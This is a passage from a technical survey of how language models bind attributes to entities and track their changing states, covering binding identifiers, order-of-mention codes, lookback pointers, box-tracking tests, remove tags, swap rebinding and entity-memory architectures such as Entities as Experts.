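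Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, made swaps of this kind in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. In their main task, a text states that Alice lives in the capital of one country and Bob in the capital of another, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. When they replaced the vectors for Alice's country with those for the first country in another text, the model answered that Alice lived in the new country's capital, and its answer for Bob stayed the same.

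### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt's explanation is that the model marks an entity and its attribute with a shared label, which they call a binding identifier. For the *k*-th pair in a text, with entity *e* and attribute *a*, they propose

entity vector = *f*_E(*e*) + *b*_E(*k*)

attribute vector = *f*_A(*a*) + *b*_A(*k*).

The *f* terms depend only on the words, and the *b* terms depend only on the pair. The model answers a question about an entity by retrieving the attribute with the matching identifier.

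The difference between two identifiers is easy to estimate, even though *b* itself can't be observed directly. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between second and first attributes over 500 samples, which should cancel out the effects of the particular words. They then added this average to the first attribute's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Suppose that the first attribute, "red", is (5, 0) plus the identifier (0, 1), and the second, "blue", is (2, 0) plus the identifier (0, 3). The difference between the identifiers is (0, 2), so "red" changes from (5, 1) to (5, 3) and "blue" from (2, 3) to (2, 1), which swaps their identifiers but leaves their colours unchanged.

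The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the original text after such an exchange.

| Identifiers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the attributes | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the entities | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of identifiers made the model give the other person's city almost every time, whereas choosing at random between the two cities would have given the right city about half the time. Exchanging both sets restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

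The identifiers also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers in texts with three pairs, which left accuracy near the chance level of 33%, and then inserted identifiers estimated from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 80% with identifiers from texts about who likes which food and to 71% with those from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own identifiers. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. However, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters used a different mechanism in a multiple-choice task, storing the letter of an option directly in the vectors for the option's text, with no shared label.

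### Order of mention

The identifiers seem to encode largely the order in which entities are mentioned. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used texts that list seven objects and the box each one is in, beginning, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They looked for the directions along which the vectors for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one of these directions arranged the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their names.

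The researchers then moved the vector for the first box along this direction. One step changed the model's answer for Box Z from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". A third step gave "map" again and a fourth skipped the coat and gave "string", so the steps did not match the list perfectly in this example. Across 1,000 texts for each of six relations, such as who sells or moves an object, three steps most often produced the fourth object, as expected from counting one object per step. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia showed the same pattern.

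This can be reconciled with Feng and Steinhardt, who exchanged the positions of two entities and found almost no change in the answers. They changed only the token positions used by the attention mechanism, after the model had computed the vectors. Dai and colleagues' measure tracks the order of entities, not tokens. When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of a text, every later token moved, but the value along the order direction hardly changed. The vector for a box therefore records something like "second box" rather than "twelfth word".

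A count alone does not bind an attribute to an entity. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes appeared in the same order but were unrelated, and the direction tracked the order almost as well. The model can use the count for binding because entities and attributes in these lists come in matching order. The study examined only the vectors in the question, so it doesn't show how the model sets up the count while reading.

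### Pointers that look back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models use the order in which entities are mentioned to reach an answer. In the test stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper studies Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and also tests Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

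The study found that the model uses two lookups to answer a question about Bob and the bottle. The vector for "beer" contains the order numbers of Bob and the bottle, which work like an address. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of the same numbers reach the last token and work like a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's order number, which marks it as the first drink. The second lookup uses that number to retrieve the word "beer".

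The best evidence for two separate steps comes from copying the last token's vector from one story into another. In the original story, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The other story has Carla and her cup first and contains new drinks, so its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. Copying the vector from the other story into the original after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original. The copied vector must therefore have contained "first drink" and not yet "tea".

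Prakash and colleagues traced a similar lookup for sentences stating that one character can see what the other is doing. They chose models that did well on the task and intervened only on stories that the models answered correctly. In the simplest condition, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version only 35%. The results therefore show how a model works when it answers correctly, and weaker models may do something else.

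### Several routes to the same answer

A count works well with only two characters, because each is either first or last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that the count becomes unreliable for groups in the middle of the list. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks.

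They distinguish three ways of finding an answer: by the group's position in the list, by the word in the question, and by a direct pointer to the answer word. Their test separates the three by copying the last token's vector between texts, as in this invented example:

> The square is red, the circle is blue, the star is green, the heart is pink. What colour is the heart?
>
> The circle is red, the square is green, the star is blue, the heart is pink. What colour is the square?

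The answers are "pink" and "green". If the vector from the second question replaces the one from the first, each mechanism predicts a different answer to the first question.

| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "Second group" | Blue |
| Word | "Square" | Red |
| Direct pointer | A pointer to "green" | Green |

For groups at the beginning or end of a list of 20, the models' answers followed position. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the predicted position, as if the model had only approximate position information. The rest followed the word or the direct pointer.

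The direction of the question determines which of these two dominates. When "red" comes after "square", a model that reads from left to right can't include "red" in the vector for "square". It therefore can't answer "Which shape is red?" by finding a "square" marked with "red", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it uses the direct pointer instead. To check that this is a pointer, they copied the vector from one text into the model's processing of another text that did not contain the first text's answer. If the vector had contained the answer, the model would still have produced it. The model did so only when they copied the vector one layer later, after it had retrieved the word.

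They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*_P · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*_L · [*i* = *l*] + *w*_R · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups indicated by position, word and pointer, and the weights *w* are learned from data. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. *N* is a bell curve, which is wider for groups in the middle. For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula with position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability.

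Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 exaggerates what the other two mechanisms contribute, because the position-only formula puts all the probability on a single group. Position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84 when the bell curve replaces that formula, depending on which part of the group is the answer. Much of the improvement therefore comes from treating position as approximate.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the word mechanism weakened, and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except the first group. They suggest this could explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

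### A grid of entities and relations

A single count is not enough to locate an attribute when a text gives several for each entity. Suppose a text gives Sean's birthplace and current home, then Jose's, and Jose now lives in Berlin. Finding "Berlin" takes two numbers, one for the person's position (second) and one for the relation's (also second). Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, report that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B use this kind of two-number code.

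A linear regression could predict an attribute's entity number and relation number from two to five directions of its vector at layer 15. *R*² stayed at about 0.95 across 13 text patterns that differed in which entities had which relations. On a plot of the two main directions, the attributes form a grid, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

When the researchers moved an attribute's vector across this grid, the model's score for that attribute was highest in its own cell and fell gradually outside it. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions also lowered accuracy sharply, while random directions had little or no effect, so the model evidently uses the code to choose its answer.

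Relations with similar meanings have similar positions on the grid, so the second number is more than a count. The code also varies with the subject of the text. For example, a regression fitted to texts about cities did not always work on texts about occupations. The fit improved when the researchers first shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two subjects. However, they calculated a separate shift for each cell, so the shift contains information about the right cell. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence for a common code than Feng and Steinhardt's transfers between tasks.

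The studies agree that binding information is largely separate from word meaning, and that changing it changes the models' answers predictably. They disagree mainly about how far order of mention explains binding. Part of this disagreement comes from the length of the lists. All the studies rely mostly on artificial texts, in which order is an unusually good guide to binding.

### Reading whole statements from the vectors

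In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed propositional probes to recover complete statements from a model's vectors. An ordinary probe might find "square" and "red" in the vectors, whereas a propositional probe also uses the information that binds them to produce "the square is red". Such a probe could show whether a model's answer differs from what its vectors encode about the text.

In the 2026 study, Dai and colleagues tested their grid on texts that agreed with or contradicted gender stereotypes. A text might say that a nurse lives in Singapore and a chief executive in Canada, and then that the person in Singapore is male and the one in Canada female. The executive is therefore a woman, but a model that relied on stereotypes would pair "female" with the nurse. The researchers used the grid to identify, from the vector for "female", which person it belonged to. They were right 95%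 of the time when the text agreed with the stereotype and 94% when it contradicted it. Both figures are higher than the average accuracy reported for the method behind propositional probes. The near-equal scores suggest that the vectors contain the pairing stated in the text, even when it contradicts the stereotype.

### Two characters at one token

In all the mechanisms described so far, a token holds information about one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether one token can hold information about several. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each character's description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and saved the vector at layer 45 of 64 for the full stop after every sentence.

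At each full stop, their probe predicts the trait of the current character and of all the earlier ones. It consists of several linear classifiers, called slots, each of which can learn a different code for the same traits. A separate part of the probe decides how much weight each slot gets for each character:

prediction for character *e* = softmax(α₁*z*₁ + α₂*z*₂ + … + α_K*z*_K)

Here *z*ₖ is the output of slot *k*, and the weights α depend on the character and the token. Softmax turns the total into probabilities. Accuracy over all characters and positions was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing. One slot would be enough if the model used the same code for every character, so the gains from adding slots suggest that it does not.

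One slot specialised in the character being described, and the probe predicted that character's trait almost perfectly. Another specialised in the previous character, also with high accuracy. The probe predicted the traits of earlier characters much less accurately, except for those of the first character. The weights of the two main slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" along nearly unrelated directions in its vectors.

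To test whether the model uses the second code, Bogdan and Lindsey gave it short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and changed the vectors either at Alice's tokens or at Bob's, which contain the second code for Alice. Each experiment had 200 trials.

| Question | Change at Alice's tokens | Change at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
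| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Changes the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Changes the answer | No effect |

The model uses the second code to relate two neighbours but not to answer direct questions about one of them, although a probe can read the answer from it. However, the last two experiments changed Bob's tokens while leaving Alice's intact. They therefore show that the model gets Alice's trait from her own tokens when those are intact, not that it can't use the copy.

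A harder test attaches two bindings to one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to complete a statement about what Alice or Bob prepares or consumes, without writing out any reasoning first. At "food", the model would need to store both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it.

On 400 such prompts, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Even 75% accuracy would not count as success, because a model could reach it by storing one binding for each object and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently.

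Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same information, so the words themselves did not cause the errors. These models also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can hold its own binding.

Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the two best models do this. The models might hold both bindings in one vector, or keep one at "food" and the other at the full stop. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the difficulty by splitting the sentence into two.

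### Whether binding needs a built-in memory

None of the open models in these studies has a built-in entity memory, yet they bind attributes to entities, and interventions show that their answers depend on these bindings. A model therefore does not need such a memory for short texts. Training without coreference labels has even produced a count much like EntityNLM's numbering of entities. Information about an entity stays at the tokens where the text gave it, rather than in a separate store, and attention retrieves it from there.

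The case for an explicit entity memory is stronger where these mechanisms fail. A store with one record per entity would still have a record of the tenth item in a list of 20, and it could hold what Alice prepares separately from what Bob consumes. But no one has compared a model that has such a memory with an ordinary one on these tests. In the model families Bogdan and Lindsey tested, the more capable models always did better on the shared-word sentences, so ordinary model development may solve that problem without a new component.

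Most of the tests also mention each entity only once before the question, so they provide little evidence about whether the count stays with a person who is called "Tom Brandt", then "he", then "the buyer", as a single record would ensure. The texts also describe no changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a text does describe changes, models gather the relevant information once the question is clear instead of keeping a running record.

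## Whether models follow entities as their situation changes

A correct pairing can go out of date within a sentence:

> The apple is in Box 1. The pear is in Box 2. Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 2.

After the first two sentences, a model that has bound each fruit to its box can answer any question about them. After the third, the apple is no longer in Box 1. A model that only looks up the original pairs of fruit and box will answer "the apple" for Box 1, which is empty, and will leave the apple out of Box 2. A model that uses only the latest sentence will also fail, because that sentence doesn't mention the pear. The model has to combine the original pairs with the move. If the text continues with "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 3", the new sentence names no fruit, so the model has to work out what Box 2 held by then.

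### Ingredients in a recipe

Gupta and Durrett (2019), in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*, tested BERT and the first GPT on recipes. For each step, the model had to predict whether a given ingredient was in use, alone or in a mixture. Eggs, for example, are still in use when the cook pours the batter into a tin.

The researchers first trained GPT in the usual way, so the network processed the recipe with no indication of which ingredient the question was about. A small classifier then combined the network's output with a vector for the ingredient. The better of two versions had an F1 of 68.0, lower than the 74.6 scored by a rule that counts an ingredient as present from its first mention onwards. When the researchers put the ingredient's name in front of the recipe, so that it could influence every later vector, F1 rose to 82.0. This method needs a separate run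 for each ingredient.

Even then, the model relied heavily on surface clues. A version that received only the current step scored 71.7, since words like "add" and "mixture" suggest that many ingredients are in use. The full model was right in only 51% of the 1,049 cases where an ingredient came back into use as part of a mixture.

The entity memories of the time did no better. On ProPara, a set of questions about scientific processes, BERT correctly answered 52.6% of the questions about when something came into being, moved or ceased to exist, while the recurrent entity network, which has updatable memory slots, answered 18.8%. Pretraining seems to have mattered more than a built-in memory. On the recipes, GPT was 84.2% accurate, compared with 72.9% for a smaller network without pretraining.

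### Reading and editing the state of a beaker

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reported more encouraging results for BART and T5, two transformers in which one part encodes a text and another generates a continuation. Each text in one dataset, Alchemy, lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers trained the models to predict the next instruction, froze them, and trained a linear probe on the vectors for each beaker's opening description. Those vectors can reflect later instructions because the encoder uses the words on both sides.

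With T5, the probe correctly identified the final contents of 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% when assuming that nothing had changed. It got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases. T5 without the extra training on Alchemy still reached 74.1%, while networks without pretraining reached at most 64.9%, so most of the information came from pretraining.

Li and colleagues then edited the vectors. They took two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first, which should represent both beakers as empty. With the edited vectors, 75% of T5's next instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% for the first text's original vectors and 29% for the second's.

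*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) showed that the probe's success came almost entirely from easy cases. Most beakers had not changed, and many of the rest were empty, which a model can infer from a single word such as "drain". On the remaining 12.4% of the data, the probe was right 3.1% of the time. A linear probe can miss information, so this doesn't prove that T5 lacked it. The editing experiment shows that the model's output depends on these vectors. But it used only beakers that a single instruction had emptied, so it provides no evidence of tracking over several steps.

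### A test that blocks the shortcuts

Kim and Schuster designed a test with seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects. A program randomly chooses the starting contents and then twelve instructions to put an object into a box, remove one or move one. The model has to complete "Box 3 contains" with exactly the right objects. No single word reveals a box's contents, and general knowledge doesn't help, since a book is no more likely to be in Box 3 than in Box 5. Kim and Schuster reported accuracy by how many instructions had affected the box, and gave separate results for boxes whose contents differed from their starting contents.

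GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's starting contents. GPT-3.5 was the only model in the main comparison that consistently beat a baseline of guessing among the objects mentioned with the box. It was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes. When the researchers added instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 3", its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as changes accumulated.

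Smaller models could learn the task. After training on it, the base version of T5 was nearly perfect, while the same network without pretraining mostly answered that the box was empty. Pretraining on text therefore gave T5 something useful for tracking, although the ability appeared only after further training.

### Code, size and the form of the test

GPT-3.5's pretraining data included a large amount of code. Kim and Schuster found that a GPT-3.5 model trained on code but not on human feedback could also track the boxes, while GPT-3 models trained on human demonstrations could not. They suggest that code teaches models to follow changing values, because programs often set a variable and later change it. But OpenAI had published little about these models, so they may have differed in other ways.

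In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) ran the box test on open models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 families. They found that a 13-billion-parameter model tracked entities robustly after training on 500 billion extra tokens of code, while a 7-billion-parameter model did so only after 2 trillion tokens of code.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that these requirements come from the artificial form of the test. Their August 2026 study uses short stories about someone tidying a room, with up to four objects and four places. In one version of the task, a model passes if it gives a higher probability to a continuation in which the person takes the object from the right place than to one in which they take it from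 a wrong place, so guessing scores 50%.

People who chose between the two continuations were right 79.3% of the time. The accuracy of Pythia, a family of open models, rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level of complexity, while people's accuracy fell from 89% on the simplest stories to 76% on the hardest they saw. Replacing the objects with made-up words changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points.

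The result for the small models is weaker than it looks. In several of the published examples, the wrong continuation names a place that the story hasn't mentioned, so a model could pass by preferring words that have already appeared. Objects in the examples move at most once after they are first placed, whereas a box in the other test can change seven times. The results also don't rule out a role for code, since Pythia's training data contained some.

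Newer models still lose accuracy over many steps. In May 2026, Tang and colleagues published results for Llama-3.1-70B on a reworded version of the box test, with two worked examples in the prompt. The last row of the table shows the expected accuracy if every change had the same 8.5% risk of error.

| Changes to the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.5% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 55.3% |
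| Constant risk per change | 91.5% | 83.7% | 76.6% | 70.1% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 53.7% |

The match is close except in the sixth column, so the model's errors seem to accumulate steadily rather than begin at some limit. Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, so we can infer little from the results about how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### How models handle "put" and "remove"

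Tang and colleagues also investigated how models arrive at their answers, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained probes on the vector for the last word of "Box 1 contains the". Probes trained to locate every object in the text stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in Box 1 were close to 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. The vector therefore represents the box in question at the point of answering, but not the whole situation. They also found no sign that the model works through the box's earlier states one layer at a time.

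The model processes an instruction to put an object in a box much as it processes a statement that the object is there. After "Put the watch into Box 1", it binds the watch to the box with the same kind of order information that it uses for "The peach is in Box 1". Some of the attention heads involved are different, but the order information occupies the same directions in the vectors. When asked what Box 1 contains, the model retrieves both objects.

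When told to "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the word "jar" with what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, rather than deleting the pair of jar and Box 2. The tag makes the jar a less likely answer than the other objects in the text, even if the question is about another box. When the researchers erased the tag from the vector for "jar", the model listed the jar again, while erasing it at the box number had no such effect. When told to move an object, the model both tags the object and binds it to its new box.

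The original test can't reveal this flaw because each object in it exists only once, so suppressing the object everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which suppressing an object everywhere should cause an error. The table gives shortened examples and shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Text | Question | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
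|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3? | Hat | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3? | Pill | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0? | Peach | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is the least convincing, because a person might take "Box 0" for a slip and remove the hat from Box 3. The second situation doesn't allow that kind of misreading. In both, erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures, which is good evidence that the tag caused most of them. In the third, the larger model almost never failed, so it must have some way of letting a later "put" override the tag.

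### Redirecting the lookup after a swap

A month later, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied an instruction that names no objects. Here is an invented example:

> Box A contains the cup, Box B the key and Box C the pen. Swap the contents of Box A and Box B. What does Box A contain?

A model could rewrite the pairs as soon as it reaches the swap, so that Box A is bound to the key. Oh and Demberg propose that it instead keeps the original pairs and applies the swap when it looks up the answer. If the pairs have the binding numbers 1, 2 and 3, the swap acts as a rule:

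ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, ρ(3) = 3.

The question about Box A starts with number 1. The rule changes this to 2, so the model retrieves the key, which has had number 2 from the start.

They tested this by copying vectors between texts in two Gemma and two Llama models. Information about the object went from its original mention to the answer without passing through the vectors for its new box. Copying the vector at the end of the swap sentence mainly affected the answer about one box, while copying the vector just before the answer had a stronger effect and changed the answers about all the boxes. Some information about the swap is available early, but the model does most of the computation after it reads the question.

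In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly. The full model answered 100% correctly, and random sets of heads answered 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. One group of these 38 heads finds the right pair. When the researchers changed the binding number this group used to find it, the group's attention switched to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. In the Llama models, changing the number used to find the pair had little effect, and changing the numbers stored with the boxes and objects had more. The models seem to share a general strategy but implement it differently.

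Oh and Demberg consider their findings consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, and both accounts agree on the main point that the model keeps the original pairs and works out the current state when it needs an answer. They differ in how the model represents an instruction. For a removal, it marks the object regardless of the box, whereas for a swap it links the two boxes without marking their objects. The wording may explain this difference, because "Swap the contents of Box A and Box B" names no object for the model to mark. If so, a swap should not cause the errors that the remove tag causes, although neither paper tests a swap between boxes that hold the same kind of object.

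It is also unclear whether models can apply the redirection more than once. Each question in the swap study depended on only one swap, even when the text contained a second as a distraction. If A swaps with B and then B with C, the model has to apply two rules in the right order. An entity memory that updated its records at each swap would avoid this problem, since every lookup would start from the current state.

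### Teaching tracking through the training text

Developers can also add information about entities to the training text without changing the architecture. Toshniwal tried this with BART on the beaker texts. During training, the model sometimes had to write out the current contents of the beakers as well as predict the next instruction.

| Training | Beakers correct | All seven correct | Possible next instruction |
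|---|---|---|---|
| Next instruction only | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48% |
| Contents as a separate task | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| Contents sometimes written before the instruction | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

The first two columns exaggerate the improvement, because a linear probe supplied the ordinary model's answers, while the other two models generated theirs in a format they had been trained on. The last column is a fairer comparison. It shows how often the next instruction that the model ranked highest was possible to carry out, unlike, for example, draining an empty beaker. Choosing at random scores about 46%, so the ordinary model was hardly using the state. This also limits what we can conclude from Li and colleagues' editing experiment. Their edits changed what the model wrote, but a model trained in the same way made little use of the state when choosing between possible and impossible instructions.

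Ordinary text doesn't label its entities' states, so Toshniwal used a coreference system to insert earlier mentions after later ones in passages from novels. The bicycle story would read something like "He [Tom Brandt] rode it". Training GPT-2 on this text raised its accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, from 59.1% to 61.3%. Most of the gain was on nouns and names. Perplexity hardly changed, at 4.58 compared with 4.59.

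A chess experiment shows how the benefit depends on the amount of data. Toshniwal trained a network with GPT-2's design from scratch on lists of moves such as "g1f3", which gives a piece's starting and ending squares but not its type. Some moves in the training games began with a letter for the piece, but the test moves had none. After 51 to 100 moves, the network received the starting square of the next move and had to predict a legal destination.

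| Training games | Moves only | With some piece letters |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% |

When the network was trained on few games, the letters greatly improved tracking. In 1,000 tests, they cut moves that were impossible for that kind of piece from 168 to 20, but they did not reduce moves that ran into another piece. With 200,000 games, the network learned to track the pieces from the moves alone, and the letters no longer helped it choose a legal move. A recurrent network, which can't look back at earlier moves and must carry the position in its hidden state, reached 93.4% when trained on the same 200,000 games without letters.

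## Separate stores of facts about entities

Tracking boxes or chess pieces requires following changes within one text. Most entity memories proposed since 2019 instead store facts that stay the same across texts, such as where Charles Darwin was born. Unlike EntityNLM's memory, these stores are filled before the model reads the text, and reading does not change them.

Such a store does not resolve coreference. A model can't learn from an entry for Darwin that "he" in a passage refers to Darwin, and an encyclopedia has no entry for Tom Brandt or his bicycle. In most designs, the model must identify which entity the text is about before it can retrieve anything, so the store depends on the ability that Liu and colleagues found lacking in 2019.

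### Entities as Experts

*Entities as Experts* (Févry et al., 2020) gave a transformer a table with one learned vector for each of a million Wikipedia entities. An ordinary model has to build its representation of Charles Darwin from the words "Charles" and "Darwin", which also appear in the names of the Charles River and the city of Darwin. With the table, the model can retrieve a single vector learned from passages that mention him, and it can retrieve the same vector for "the father of natural selection".

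The model has twelve layers like those of BERT-base, with the memory between the fourth and the fifth. It uses the memory as follows:

1. After the fourth layer, a small classifier marks each token as the beginning of a mention, the inside of one, or neither.
2. For each mention, the model joins the vectors of the first and last tokens and multiplies them by a learned matrix, *h* = *W*[*x*_first; *x*_last]. The result is the query, which has 256 numbers, like the entity vectors.
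3. The model scores each entity vector *e*ⱼ by its product with the query, *e*ⱼ · *h*, and keeps the 100 entities with the highest scores.
4. It computes a weighted sum of their vectors, with weights that are proportional to exp(*e*ⱼ · *h*) and add up to 1.
5. It converts this sum to the size of a token vector, adds it to the vector of the mention's first token, and runs the remaining eight layers.

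Suppose the naturalist scores 3 as a match for "Darwin", the Australian city scores 1, the Charles River scores 0, and the other candidates score far lower. The weights are then 84%, 11% and 4%, so the vector the model adds to the text is mostly the naturalist's.

The training text is Wikipedia with a fifth of the mentions hidden. The model learns to find the mentions, predict the hidden words, and link mentions to the right entities. Wikipedia's hyperlinks supply the labels for linking. For example, where "Darwin" links to the naturalist's page, training moves the query closer to the naturalist's vector. Only 12% of the mentions have a hyperlink, and training gives no guidance on which vector to fetch for the rest. Wikipedia's editors rarely link pronouns, so the model gets almost no training in fetching Darwin's vector for "he".

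Févry and colleagues gave the model trivia questions to answer without consulting any text. On the TriviaQA test questions, their model of 367 million parameters answered 53.4% correctly, compared with 43.4% for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters and 50.1% for one with 11 billion. But the largest T5 reached 61.6% after extra pretraining in which the hidden words were likely answers, mostly entities. As with CorefBERT, a change in the training task produced a gain that might have seemed to require a new component, although this T5 was thirty times the size of Févry and colleagues' model.

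Results on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, depend on the kind of answer. The model scored 37.4% on T-REx, the part that focuses on common entities, compared with 32.3% for BERT-large. On questions whose answers name no entity, such as "fly" or "happy", the model scored 10.7% and BERT-large scored 19.2%. Their averages over all four parts were almost identical.

### Separating the memory from its size and its labels

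The full model has more parameters than BERT-base and also learns from entity labels, so either difference could explain its results. Févry and colleagues trained several other versions on the same text to find out.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Hidden words guessed | T-REx | TriviaQA (development) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no entity vectors | 110 | 45.0% | 29.7% | – |
| 12 layers, entity vectors used only to name entities at the end | 366 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 37.7% |
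| 12 layers, memory without entity labels | 366 | 46.9% | 30.0% | – |
| 12 layers, memory with entity labels | 367 | 56.9% | 37.4% | 43.2% |
| 24 layers, no entity vectors | 340 | 53.4% | 31.4% | – |

The second version has almost all the parameters of the full model and the same kind of labels, but it can't use the entity vectors while processing the text. It predicts hidden words no better than the plain model. The third version can fetch vectors but has no labels to organise them, and it gains two points. Most of the improvement therefore needs both the memory and the labels. Papalampidi and colleagues found much the same with their story-writing model, which performed worse when its memory was added without supervision.

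The 24-layer model in the last row is the fairest comparison for size. It has nearly as many parameters as the model with the memory and uses all of them for every word, yet it does worse on T-REx and slightly worse at predicting hidden words. Its perplexity is a little better, at 10.3 compared with 11.0, because the model with the memory tends to be overconfident when it is wrong.

### Changing a fact without retraining

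A learned vector for Darwin is no easier to read or correct than the rest of the network. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, therefore added a second memory to the same model, made of 1.54 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom. The model computes a key for each pair of subject and relation from their learned vectors,

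*a* = *W*[*s*; *r*],

and the key leads to the matching objects. To complete "Charles Darwin was born in", the model compares its vector for the blank with the keys and fetches the objects of the best match. It then combines the fetched vector *f* with its own guess from the text, *c*:

*q* = λ*c* + (1 − λ)*f*.

Here λ is the model's estimate of the probability that no stored fact applies. If λ is 0.2, the answer depends mostly on the store.

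On FreebaseQA, another set of trivia questions, the model with stored facts reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for Entities as Experts trained with the same settings. On the questions that the stored facts could answer, it reached 73.9%, compared with 59.1%.

Verga and colleagues then tested whether the model could use facts absent from its training. They removed every pretraining passage that contained both a question's entity and its answer, and deleted the corresponding facts from the store. Accuracy was 38.7%. Restoring the facts to the store, without further training, raised accuracy to 48.0%, about halfway to the 56.5% achieved by a model that had the facts throughout.

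Replacing a fact worked much less well. When the researchers changed the stored answers to plausible false ones, the model gave the new answer only 30% of the time. It had also learned the old answers from its pretraining text, and these competed with the new ones in the store.

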